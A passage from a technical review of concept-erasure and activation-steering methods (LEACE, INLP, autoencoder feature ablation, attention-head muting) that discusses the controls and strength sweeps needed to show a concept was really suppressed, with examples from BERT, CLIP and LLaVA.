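The table compares the operations on this example. The last column gives the average squared distance that an activation moves.

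| Operation | Mean with concept | Mean without | Best linear classifier afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 84.1% | 0 |
| Subtract (2, 1) from every image | (0, 0) | (−2, −1) | 84.1% | 5 |
| Project out (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 69.1% | 3 |
| Project out (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 50% | 3.9 |
| LEACE | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 50% | 2.5 |
| Shift each class to the overall mean | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 50% | 1.25 |

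The edit in the last row changes the activations least, but it requires knowing, while the model is running, which images contain the concept. EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* describes this case and another in which the edit can be any function of the activation but cannot use that information.

The difference between LEACE and INLP is larger in real models. Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech (noun, verb and so on, 18 tags in all) from the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing the most common one. Removing part of speech harmed word prediction most at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, so the choice of method also affected what the experiment seemed to show about BERT. When an edit deletes almost half of the dimensions, it is hard to attribute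 the harm to the loss of the concept.

### Autoencoder features and attention heads

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x by adding up features, each a direction n multiplied by a strength f(x). What the sum misses is the reconstruction error. To suppress a concept, one can set the strengths of the chosen features to zero and use the altered sum in place of x. There are two ways to handle the error. Adding it back gives

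x′ = x − (sum of f(x)·n over the chosen features)

so an image on which none of these features fires stays exactly as it was. Leaving the error out changes every image. If the autoencoder captures 90% of the variance in the activations, the error's typical size is √0.1, or about 32%, of an activation's typical distance from the average. That may be larger than the contribution of the features being removed. Accuracy may therefore fall even if the edit changes no features at all, and a fair test compares the suppressed model with one that uses the unaltered reconstruction. Chatzoudis and colleagues have a separate reconstruction mode in their algorithm, which makes this comparison possible.

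Setting a feature to zero also differs from projecting out its direction. Suppose a feature with direction (1, 0) fires on the activation (4, 3) with strength 3 rather than 4, perhaps because the sparsity penalty in training pushes strengths down. Setting the feature to zero and adding the error back gives (1, 3), whereas projection gives (0, 3). Other features may also encode the rest of the concept. In the autoencoders of Joseph and colleagues, 300 to 700 features fire on a typical patch token.

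Some researchers use a negative multiplier to remove more. In *SAUCE*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) multiplied the chosen features by −0.5 in the image encoders of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. If the autoencoder's reconstruction error is kept, this subtracts 1.5 times each feature's contribution, and (4, 3) becomes (−0.5, 3). But they passed the autoencoder's output to the next layer without the error, so part of any change they measured may come from imperfect reconstruction.

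Silencing an attention head removes a component of the network and not a direction. The attention step in a layer of CLIP ViT-L/14 adds up the outputs of 16 heads:

Attention(z) = h₁(z) + h₂(z) + … + h₁₆(z)

Silencing head 5 means replacing its output h₅(z) with zero or with its average over many images. This deletes everything that varies in the output, including information unrelated to the concept. The concept remains wherever other heads or the MLPs write it, so silencing works best when a few heads specialise in the concept.

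### What a nonlinear classifier can still find

After projection, the two classes in the (2, 1) example have identical distributions, because they had the same spread to begin with, and no classifier of any kind can tell them apart. In general, equal means do not guarantee this. Suppose that an activation's first number is 2 or −2, equally often, when the concept is present, and 0 when it is absent. Both means are zero, so the concept is linearly erased and LEACE changes nothing. But the absolute value of the number identifies the concept every time. A network can compute it with two simple units:

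|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The MLPs in a vision transformer can compute nonlinear functions, so the model's later layers may still use a linearly erased concept.

Ravfogel and colleagues found such a remainder in their word vectors. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier identified gender no better than chance, but a network with one hidden layer still identified it with 85.0% accuracy. Another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, did no better than chance on the same vectors. The failure of a single nonlinear classifier is therefore weak evidence that the concept is gone.

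*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to remove CelebA facial attributes from the embeddings of four image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE), then measured how well classifiers could still rank images by attribute. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random image with the attribute ranks above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. On the images used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new images, linear classifiers averaged 0.538 to 0.554 depending on the encoder, only slightly above chance, because the class means in a sample only approximate the true ones. A small nonlinear network averaged 0.863 to 0.903, so LEACE had removed very little of the information that a nonlinear classifier can use.

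One response is to project with a nonlinear probe. If f(x) is the probe's score, with zero meaning undecided, *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes an edit of the form

x′ = x − [f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖²] · ∇f(x)

where ∇f(x) is the direction in which the score rises fastest at x. For a linear probe without a constant term, this is ordinary projection. For a nonlinear one, the direction varies from image to image, and repeating the procedure with new probes does not remove whole dimensions as INLP does.

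Removing a direction protects against the kind of probe used to fit that direction, but other kinds may still detect the concept. Belrose and colleagues point out that earlier nonlinear methods, based on kernels, did not generalise well from one kernel to another. They conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

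### Concepts that remain within a class

Erasing a concept over a whole set of images can also leave it linearly detectable within part of the set. In a hypothetical version of the Waterbirds example, each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a land bird, and the second is 1 for a water background and 0 for land. As before, both birds are equally common, and water appears behind 90% of waterbirds and 10% of land birds.

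The mean difference between the two backgrounds is therefore (0.8, 1). LEACE sets the second number to 0.5 for every image. The first becomes 0.6 for a waterbird over water, 1.4 for a waterbird over land, −0.4 for a land bird over water and 0.4 for a land bird over land. It now averages 0.5 for both backgrounds, as the theorem requires. But among waterbirds alone, the background is obvious from the first number, which is 0.6 over water and 1.4 over land. The edit also makes the birds harder to tell apart. Waterbirds over water and land birds over land make up 90% of the images, and their activations are now 0.2 apart instead of about 1.4.

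He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. When the concept and the task are correlated, no edit can linearly erase the concept both overall and within each task class while keeping any linear signal for the task. In their main example, the task was to detect a collapsed lung on chest radiographs, and the unwanted concept was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. Of 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. On embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on radiographs, LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. Within groups of patients with the same diagnosis, the best attacker still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870.

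Erasing the tube separately within each diagnosis kept the collapsed-lung score at 0.865 and left the tube about as detectable within each diagnosis as LEACE did. The tube and the diagnosis are still correlated, so the diagnosis remains a good clue about the tube. In CelebA, where most attributes are only weakly correlated, the choice between the two methods made little difference on average.

The same problem appears when someone retrains a classifier after erasure. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. They measured bias as the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised a profession correctly. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but fitting a new classifier to the edited representations brought it back up to 0.158. LEACE had equalised the mean representations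 of men and women across all biographies but not within each profession, which may be why the gap partly returned.

### Later layers and other tokens

An edit to one token leaves the concept in all the others. Suppose that someone erases a written word from the class token at layer 12 of CLIP's image encoder. In the next layer, each attention head adds a weighted mix of tokens to the class token, and the part that comes from the patches is

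a₁Mp₁ + a₂Mp₂ + … + a₅₇₆Mp₅₇₆

where the p's are the patch tokens, the a's are the attention weights and M is the head's matrix. Imagine that the word changes the mean of four patch tokens by δ and that the class token gives each of them a weight of 5%. If the weights do not depend on the word, this adds 4 × 0.05 × Mδ = 0.2Mδ to the class token's mean on images with the word. Unless M happens to cancel δ, the class means differ again and the concept is no longer linearly erased. How much of the concept returns in a particular model has to be measured.

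Editing every token at layer 12 blocks this route but leaves nonlinear ones open. In the example of 2 and −2, an MLP that computes the absolute value produces a mean of 2 with the concept and 0 without it. A linear classifier can then detect the concept again, without information from other tokens.

Belrose and colleagues therefore propose concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit LEACE at the first layer, apply it, run the edited activations through to the next layer, and fit LEACE again there. They work in this order because an edit at one layer changes the activations that reach the next, so the edits can't all be computed from the original model.

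Belrose and colleagues tested this by removing part-of-speech information from seven text-only language models. LLaMA 7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older method that also equalises the class means, but ignores correlations between dimensions, raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting each token by its frequency alone. Small differences between removal methods can therefore add up over many layers. Part of speech is a very broad concept, and Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower ones.

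## Which controls show that the concept itself was suppressed?

Suppose a steered CLIP no longer labels a photograph of a dog as "tiger" when someone writes "tiger" across it. The edit may have suppressed written words, as intended, but a general disturbance of the activations could have the same effect, as could making CLIP ignore anything near the edge of a picture. A control repeats the experiment with one part changed, chosen so that these explanations predict different results.

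### Random directions

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove a grammatical property from the last layer of BERT, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Since any removal can do harm, they also removed the same number of random directions as a basic control. If random removal does as much damage as targeted removal, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property.

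Unedited BERT predicted words with 94.1% accuracy. Removing coarse part-of-speech tags took out 264 of its 768 directions and lowered accuracy to 61.9%. Removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so BERT does appear to use these tags. A linear probe could also detect the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing that information left word prediction almost unchanged. For dependency labels, which describe how words relate grammatically, INLP removed 738 directions and accuracy fell to 7.1%. Random removal also reduced it to 12.3%, so both models were too damaged for the comparison to show much about whether BERT uses these labels.

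Removing the same number of directions does not guarantee an equally large disturbance. If u is a random direction of length 1 in a space of d dimensions, then for any activation x

average of (u · x)² = ‖x‖²/d

With 1,024 dimensions, projecting out a random direction typically moves an activation by only about 3% of its length. If the concept direction carries 5% of the activation's squared length, projecting it out moves the activation about seven times as far, so a fair control would scale up the random edit to match. Matching is simpler when steering adds or subtracts a fixed vector, because a random vector of equal length moves every activation equally far.

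A single random draw of directions can also mislead. In experiments on whether one sentence follows from another, *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that a model restricted to three random directions sometimes matched its original accuracy and sometimes fell well below it. The comparison with random removal also depends on the removal method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random removal hurt the main task more than INLP did in two of three cases. This never happened with LEACE or with projecting out mean differences, probably because these methods remove far fewer directions.

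Elazar and colleagues also checked whether INLP had removed more than the intended property. They restored the correct labels as extra inputs to BERT and retrained the output layer. For coarse part of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, about what unedited BERT reaches with the same help. For dependency labels, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP had removed other useful information.

### Shuffled labels, unrelated concepts and reversed signs

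Shuffling the concept labels tests the whole procedure for finding a direction. A researcher randomly reassigns the labels "with text" and "without text" among the photographs, computes a direction from these false labels and steers with it. If there are n photographs in each group and the activations have covariance Σ, the false mean difference averages zero and has covariance

(2/n)Σ

A control vector computed from the same activations with shuffled labels tends to lie along the directions in which activations vary most. Once scaled to the length of the real concept vector, it is a more realistic control than a vector drawn uniformly at random. If it suppresses the concept as well as the real vector does, the labels contributed nothing to the effect.

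Hewitt and Liang tested probes by giving each word an arbitrary but consistent label, and found that probes often learned these labels well. An image version might assign each animal species to group A or group B by coin toss. A probe could then succeed by recognising the species, even though the model has no concept of the groups. Elazar and colleagues argue that this check suits probing but not removal.

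Another control is to remove the direction of a real but unrelated concept, such as indoor scenes. Unlike a random vector, this direction lies in a part of the activation space that the model is known to use. If removing it protects against typographic attacks as much as removing the text direction does, the protection is not specific to text. The concept has to be unrelated to text, so indoor scenes would be a poor choice if many of them were shops full of signs.

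Reversing the sign of the steering helps to separate a concept's effect from general damage. If subtracting a direction makes a concept rarer, adding it should make the concept more common, whereas damage tends to push results the same way for both signs. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes steering the language model OLMo towards and away from social events in stories. At a strength of 16, steering towards social events raised their rate by about 17 percentage points relative to no steering, and steering away lowered it by about 24. A random direction also lowered the rate by 6.6 points, and relative to that direction the changes were +23.7 and −17.8. The two signs had opposite effects against both baselines, but the choice of baseline determines which effect looks larger. The experiment used only one random direction, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

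A full projection has no sign to reverse, so the nearest equivalent is to double the component along the direction, which should make CLIP report the written word more often.

### Autoencoders, prompts and tuning

Steering with a sparse autoencoder needs a control run with the unaltered reconstruction and another that switches off an equal number of random features, to show whether the choice of features matters. The random features should fire about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones, because switching off a feature that is already at zero does nothing.

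Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, used random features as a control on LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B. They were trying to make the model decline questions it cannot answer from the image, which means adding a behaviour rather than removing a visual concept. They added feature directions to the original activations, which avoids reconstruction error. They tested the model on UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, and scored it by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on the two kinds. The score was 35.2 without steering, 35.6 with random features and 38.7 with the selected ones. Nearly all of the gain depended on which features they chose, though they give only one figure for random features and no measure of spread.

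Comparing steering with a plain prompt shows whether steering achieves anything a written instruction does not. Hasanov and colleagues told the model to reply "unanswerable" when it could not answer from the image. On UNK-VQA, this made it refuse almost everything, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 6.1%. The prompt did better on MM-UPD, which pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version. The model handled both versions correctly in 46.8% of pairs with the prompt alone, 44.4% with steering alone and 49.2% with both. These figures are averages over the benchmark's three parts.

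They also tried raising the model's score for the "Unanswerable" option. This method scores 36.3 on UNK-VQA in their main comparison, but a larger increase in their sweep reaches 38.0, less than a point below steering. To check that steering did not merely favour one phrase, they reworded the option and reported gains of 3.3 to 3.6 points for all three wordings. However, the accuracies they list for one wording do not match the reported gain. They are 32.9% and 46.1% without steering, and 25.6% and 63.0% with it, which give harmonic means of 38.4 and 36.4. That would be a loss of two points.

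Tuning on the test images can overstate a gain. Suppose five strengths all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests each on a different set of 200 images. Each result has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points, and the best of the five will on average be 3.3 points too high. Testing all five on the same images reduces this bias, while trying more settings increases it. Hasanov and colleagues' search grid for LLaVA had 216 combinations of layer, number of features, strength of the addition and other options. They chose among these on validation questions and reported results on separate test questions.

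### A fresh probe after removal

Researchers who claim that a concept was erased, not just suppressed, need to train new probes on the edited activations, both at the edited layer and at later ones. Some of these probes should be nonlinear.

Elazar and colleagues removed information about coarse part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. When they edited one of the first seven layers, the new probes came within 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points of their normal accuracy. After edits to later layers, they fell 16.6 to 46.4 points short. BERT had therefore largely restored the information after an early edit.

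### Testing the "written-word heads" of CLIP

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, applied several of these controls to five sizes of CLIP. They searched the last fifth of the layers for attention heads that respond to written words. In each selected head, they moved all of the class token's attention from the image patches to the class token itself, which stops the head from passing it information from the image. This raised accuracy under typographic attack on every model and test set.

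The method selects heads using two scores computed from sparse features of each head's output. The Clarity Score measures the similarity among images that activate a feature. Images that have only lettering in common tend to look different, so a low score suggests a text feature. The text attribution score uses images with a strip of text added along one side, and compares how strongly the text patches and the other patches drive the feature.

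As a control, Liu and colleagues muted 20 random sets of heads in each model. Each set had as many heads as the Clarity Score selection and came from the same late layers. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on ImageNet-100 photographs with added text and on clean ones.

| Model | Selected heads, with text | Random heads, with text (mean) | Random heads, with text (range) | Selected heads, clean | Random heads, clean (mean) |
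|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | −35.9 to +11.8 | −0.4 | −11.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | −45.3 to +11.7 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | −14.1 to +16.5 | −0.5 | −4.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | −19.5 to +16.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | −45.6 to +12.6 | −3.3 | −8.9 |

The selected heads beat all 20 random sets on every model. If the selection were no better than chance, this would happen with probability 1 in 21 for any one model. On ViT-bigG/14, the margin over the best random set is only 0.2 points, so the smaller loss on clean images is better evidence there. The ranges also show that a single random set would have been a weak control. On ViT-H/14, random sets recovered 7.9 points on average, a third of the gain from the selected heads. Some random sets probably included text heads by chance, which makes the comparison more demanding.

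Liu and colleagues then checked the Clarity Score by muting one head at a time on held-out images and measuring how much accuracy under attack improved. The score's ranking of heads had a correlation of 0.71 with the measured ranking on ViT-B/16 and 0.40 on ViT-H/14. The quarter of heads it ranked highest included 83% of the quarter with the largest measured effects on ViT-B/16, but only 46% on the larger ViT-H/14. Even so, muting the selected group still works on the larger model. A simpler gradient measure that needs no sparse features ranked the heads about as well, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.40. Muting heads one at a time cannot identify heads that matter only in combination.

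The confidence intervals for the main results come from a paired bootstrap. It resampled the test images 10,000 times, keeping each image's results with and without muting together, and recalculated the change in accuracy each time. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some images being harder than others.

Five models and four attack sets make 20 tests. If muting did nothing, one of these would on average still appear significant at the 5% level. Holm's correction guards against this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first failure. With heads selected by Clarity Score, 19 of the 20 results passed. The exception was ViT-L/14 on PAINT, a set of only 110 photographs, where the gain of 6.4 points amounts to seven photographs (confidence interval −2.7 to +15.5). Because these tests compare muting with no muting, they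 show that accuracy rose, but only the comparison with random heads shows that the choice of heads mattered.

Liu and colleagues tested what the text attribution score responds to by varying what the added strip contained (real words, scrambled letter shapes, a texture, a solid colour or nothing) while keeping its shape and position the same. The score detects script rather than meaning, since scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words, with a rank correlation of 0.978 on ViT-B/16 and 0.794 on ViT-H/14.

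On ViT-H/14, the score depends on lettering. Its correlation with the measured effects of muting heads was 0.35 for strips with real words and at most 0.175 for strips without lettering. On ViT-B/16, the correlation was about 0.55 for solid and blank strips, nearly the same as the 0.57 for real words, so the score there may mostly identify heads that attend to borders.

"Written-word head" is thus too strong a name for the heads this score selects. "Script-sensitive head" fits those in ViT-H/14 but is doubtful for those in ViT-B/16. The heads may still carry information about particular words. When Liu and colleagues put 100 different words on a set of images, they found that for 69% of the text features in layer 11 of ViT-B/16, at least half of the ten most activating images had the same word on them. These features could be responding to the word's shape or its meaning, and writing the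 same word in several alphabets would help distinguish the two. Muting script-sensitive heads may also make the model worse at reading signs and labels, which Liu and colleagues did not measure.

The evidence for specific heads is much weaker in generative models. Liu and colleagues set the outputs of the selected heads in Gemma-3 12B's image encoder to zero. Accuracy on the easiest attacked questions rose from 50.7% to 51.7%, but zeroing one random set of heads raised it to 51.8%. Zeroing the selected heads worked better only on the hardest questions, with 46.9% accuracy against 46.0%. They do not claim that their selection beats random heads in generative models.

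### A minimal set of controls

A claim that steering suppressed a particular concept needs at least these controls:

- At least 19 random directions, features or heads, matched to the real edit in layer, number and size of change. Beating all 19 by chance has a probability of 1 in 20. Results on clean inputs belong alongside those on attacked ones.
- Inputs that keep everything except the concept, such as scrambled letters in place of words.
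- Separate data for choosing the layer, features and strength and for reporting the result.
- An unedited reconstruction, if the method passes activations through an autoencoder.

To claim that a concept was erased, researchers also need to train new probes after steering, both linear and nonlinear. They need to compare steering with a plain prompt before claiming that it is worth using in a generative model.

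Researchers most reliably include separate tuning data as a control. Joseph and colleagues and Hasanov and colleagues both used it, while Liu and colleagues' Clarity Score selection used a fixed threshold that needed no tuning. Researchers include random baselines less consistently, and Theodoridis and colleagues had none. Joseph and colleagues describe random ablations for hair colour and backgrounds, and a comparison with CLIP's own neurons, but in their main results for written words they compare their method only with no defence and a trained defence.

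The control most often missing is a fresh probe trained after steering. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Hasanov and colleagues trained one, and neither group tried shuffled labels or the direction of an unrelated concept. The evidence from CLIP's script-sensitive heads therefore supports the claim that steering suppressed written words, but it doesn't show how much information about those words remains in the image embedding.

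## How does steering strength trade suppression against clean accuracy?

Most steering methods require someone to choose a strength. Increasing the strength usually suppresses more of the concept but also does more damage to everything else. A strength sweep measures both effects at several settings.

### Running and reading a sweep

To test the suppression of written words in CLIP, a researcher might try steering strengths of 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and measure accuracy at each one on photographs with misleading words and on the same photographs without them. Strength 0 gives the baseline for both. The range should extend until accuracy on the photographs without words clearly drops, or the sweep can't show how much steering is too much.

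Suppose setting A gives 60% accuracy on attacked images and 75% on clean ones, B gives 65% and 74%, and C gives 62% and 73%. B is better than C on both measures, so there is no reason to use C. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The settings that no other setting dominates, here A and B, form the Pareto frontier. Choosing between them depends on how much clean accuracy matters.

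Methods should be compared at an equal loss of clean accuracy, because almost any method can suppress more if it is allowed to lose more. If one method recovers 20 points of accuracy under attack and loses 5 on clean images, while another recovers 15 and loses 1, either could recover more when both lose 1 point. One solution is to set a limit on the loss in advance and run each method at the strongest setting that stays within it. Dyslexify, a defence of CLIP against written words, uses a limit of 1%.

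Strength values are not comparable between methods, or even between layers. Hasanov and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B to decline unanswerable questions. When they tried their method without the sparse autoencoder at strength 5, the model's accuracy on answerable questions was 27.3% if they edited layer 24 and 0.1% if they edited layer 16. A more useful unit is the length of the change divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer.

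### What theory predicts

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses the effect of adding αv to a language model's activations, where v is a mean difference and α is the strength. The paper proves its main results for a simplified model in which every word belongs to exactly one concept, every context contains words from only one concept, and a word is more likely after a context of its own concept. The model turns each context's activation into word scores with a single matrix and has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

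Under these assumptions, the steered probability of a word z has a simple form:

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(α · M(z)) / Z(α)

Here p(z) is the probability of word z without steering, and Z(α) makes the probabilities add up to 1. M(z) is the word's average log-probability after contexts with the concept, minus its average after contexts without it. As α increases, a word becomes more likely while its M is above the average M under the steered probabilities. That average also rises with α, so most words gain probability at first and then lose it.

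For example, suppose the next word can be "table" (M = 0), "smile" (M = 1) or "joyful" (M = 2), with probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%. At α = 2, these probabilities become 53%, 17% and 30%. "Smile" peaks at 17% near α = 2.3, and "joyful" reaches 97% at α = 5. As α increases, steering towards joy first produces varied joyful text and then the same word over and over. Subtracting the vector instead concentrates the probability on the words with the lowest M.

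The probability of the whole concept follows an S-shaped curve, so suppression has diminishing returns once the concept is rare. The cost behaves differently. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured it as the increase in cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the word that actually comes next. For small α, the increase in a given context is about

½ · Var(M) · α²

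where the variance is over the possible next words. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the cost, while the change in the concept's probability only about doubles. This makes mild steering cheap for the effect it has.

Because the formula assumes that the model was already perfect, it also implies that any steering makes the model worse overall. But a CLIP model that labels a dog as "tiger" because of a word written in the image makes an error that steering can correct. Cross-entropy is also more sensitive than accuracy. A small edit can lower the right class's score on every image without changing which class ranks first, so clean accuracy may stay flat over a range of steering strengths before it falls.

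Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in real transformers, as the steering strength α grows very large, the output depends less and less on the prompt and the cross-entropy levels off at a high value. This happens because these models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before computing word scores. If αv is ten times as long as the original activation, their sum points within 6 degrees of v, whatever the activation was.

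They tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. At each steering strength, they sampled 32 completions of 12 prompts and used another language model to judge whether the concept was present. Most of the curves plotting the concept's frequency against strength were S-shaped. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text followed a U-shaped curve centered around zero strength. In some cases, the concept became less common at high strengths because the model produced punctuation instead.

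Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps quality loss within a set limit. Their theory does not give a value for the strength, and it covers only adding mean differences in language models. They also acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts.

### A sweep for abstention

The sweeps of Hasanov and colleagues concern abstention and not a visual concept, so clean accuracy here means accuracy on answerable questions. Their score on UNK-VQA is the harmonic mean of this accuracy, a, and the accuracy at abstaining on unanswerable questions, b:

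2 · a · b / (a + b)

The harmonic mean stays low if either score is low. A model that scores 6.1% on answerable questions and 93.8% on unanswerable ones has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 11.5%.

The table compares steering with autoencoder features, steering without the autoencoder, and raising the score of the "Unanswerable" option. Both steering methods act at layer 24. The rows are in order of accuracy on answerable questions.

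| Method and strength | Answerable | Unanswerable | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Autoencoder features, 3 | 33.4% | 44.8% | 38.3 |
| Without autoencoder, 3 | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2 |
| Autoencoder features, 5 | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |
| Raised option score, 1 | 31.2% | 43.3% | 36.3 |
| Autoencoder features, 7 | 29.5% | 54.4% | 38.2 |
| Raised option score, 2 | 29.4% | 53.8% | 38.0 |

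At a clean accuracy of about 33%, the autoencoder makes almost no difference. It helps at higher strengths, because without it, accuracy at strength 4 falls to 27.5% on answerable questions, with 50.6% on unanswerable ones. Steering with features is ahead of raising the option score by 7 points when clean accuracy is about 31%, but by less than 1 point when it is about 29.5%.

Strength 5 has the best harmonic mean, but the score varies by only half a point between strengths 3 and 7, less than the width of its confidence interval at strength 5 (38.0 to 39.5). Abstention on unanswerable questions changes much more over this range, rising from 44.8% to 54.4%. Either end of the range could reasonably be chosen, depending on which kind of error matters more.

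MM-UPD counts a pair of questions as correct only if the model handles both correctly. Averaged over the benchmark's three parts, the share of correct pairs rose from 38.4% without steering to a peak of 44.4% at strength 2, then fell to 38.9% at strength 5 and 32.6% at strength 7. Hasanov and colleagues say this sweep used a prompt that encourages abstention, but the figures at strength 2 match their results without that prompt.

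The paired score penalises indiscriminate abstention. In the part where the correct answer is missing from the options, the model at strength 7 got 62.9% of the answerable versions and 55.7% of the unanswerable versions right. If these results were independent, it would get both versions right in 35% of pairs, but it did so in 21.0%, close to the lowest possible value of 18.6%. The model seems mostly to abstain on both versions of a question or on neither.

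Hasanov and colleagues used a strength of 5 at layer 24 for UNK-VQA and a strength of 2 at layer 16 for MM-UPD. The same strength can be much more disruptive at layer 16, so the lower value doesn't mean that MM-UPD needs less than half as much steering. The two benchmarks are also scored differently, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the layer from that of the metric.

### When the text breaks down first

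Addition can fail much more abruptly. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared steering methods on text-only language models. One method added the mean difference, rescaled to length 1 and multiplied by a strength factor and the concept's largest value along that direction in the training examples. They steered the models towards 100 concepts, such as loans and mortgages, while the models answered ten unrelated instructions per concept.

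A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The quality score in the table is the harmonic mean of the instruction and fluency ratings. The model's ratings agreed only roughly with those of human annotators. They matched exactly 60% of the time for concepts and 42% of the time for fluency, though answers that the model rated higher also got higher human ratings on average.

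| Strength factor | Pythia-2.8B: concept / quality | Qwen2.5-3B: concept / quality | SmolLM3-3B: concept / quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 / 1.44 | 0.29 / 1.77 | 0.29 / 1.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 / 1.01 | 0.31 / 1.78 | 0.32 / 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 1.77 | 0.34 / 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.96 / 0.09 | 0.61 / 1.47 | 0.80 / 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 1.02 / 0.06 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.30 |
| 6 | 1.11 / 0.03 | 0.83 / 0.06 | 0.27 / 0.01 |

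Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B to follow instructions. Doubling the steering factor from 0.2 to 0.4 on this model raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 but cut quality from 1.01 to 0.25. The same change had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-3B. So a factor that works on one model doesn't reliably work on another, even when the method is the same and the models are similar in size.

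The concept score on Pythia-2.8B kept rising after the text became incoherent, because the judge could still find words related to the concept. On SmolLM3-3B, the score rose to 0.92 and then fell to 0.27, slightly below its value without steering. This drop departs from the S-shaped curve and would be especially misleading in a suppression experiment. Nonsense can also leave out the concept, so a low concept score is evidence of successful suppression only if the text quality hasn't deteriorated.

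Castillo and colleagues used the harmonic mean of concept and fluency scores to choose strengths for a later part of their study. For Pythia-2.8B, they chose 0.2, which lowers quality by 0.43. If they had limited the quality loss to 0.1, they would have ruled out every nonzero factor they tried for this method on this model.

### Bounded and unbounded edits

Adding αv has no natural limit because every increase in α moves the activation further, but projection reaches its limit at full strength, when it has removed the activation's entire component along the direction.

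Moving attention is also bounded. Suppose that the class token in one attention head takes a weighted average o of the value vectors of all tokens, including its own value vector c. If someone moves a share s of its attention from each patch to the class token itself, the head's output becomes

o′ = (1 − s) · o + s · c

At s = 0 the head works normally, and at s = 1 it passes on nothing directly from the patches. Settings in between interpolate linearly between these two outputs, and no setting moves the output beyond them.

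Liu and colleagues used the full shift in CLIP's script-sensitive heads, which lowered clean accuracy by less than 1 point in all but the largest model. Partial shifts produce head outputs between the normal and fully shifted ones, so they probably reduce accuracy only slightly too, though accuracy may not change smoothly with the size of the shift. The choice of strength matters much less for these heads than for added vectors.

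Bounding an edit limits its size, but the accuracy lost within that limit depends on what else the edited heads or directions encode. For example, the same shift causes larger losses when applied to random heads. Projection is no longer bounded if its strength can exceed 1.

### Strength that depends on the input

A single strength applies the same setting to every image, including those without the unwanted concept. If the model's activations show whether the concept is present, the strength can vary with them. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, propose a general method for this, which they call DSAS. It replaces each token's activation t with

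t′ = (1 − g(t)) · t + g(t) · T(t)

where T is any steering operation and g is a number between 0 and 1. If T adds λv, the result is t + λ · g(t) · v, so the effective strength is λ · g(t).

A logistic classifier at each layer computes g, which scales the edit for each token, so a token with g = 0.9 gets 90% of the full edit. For toxic language, the classifier was trained on 32 toxic and 32 ordinary sentences, using each sentence's average activation because individual tokens had no labels. To limit overfitting, the activations were first reduced to five dimensions with PCA.

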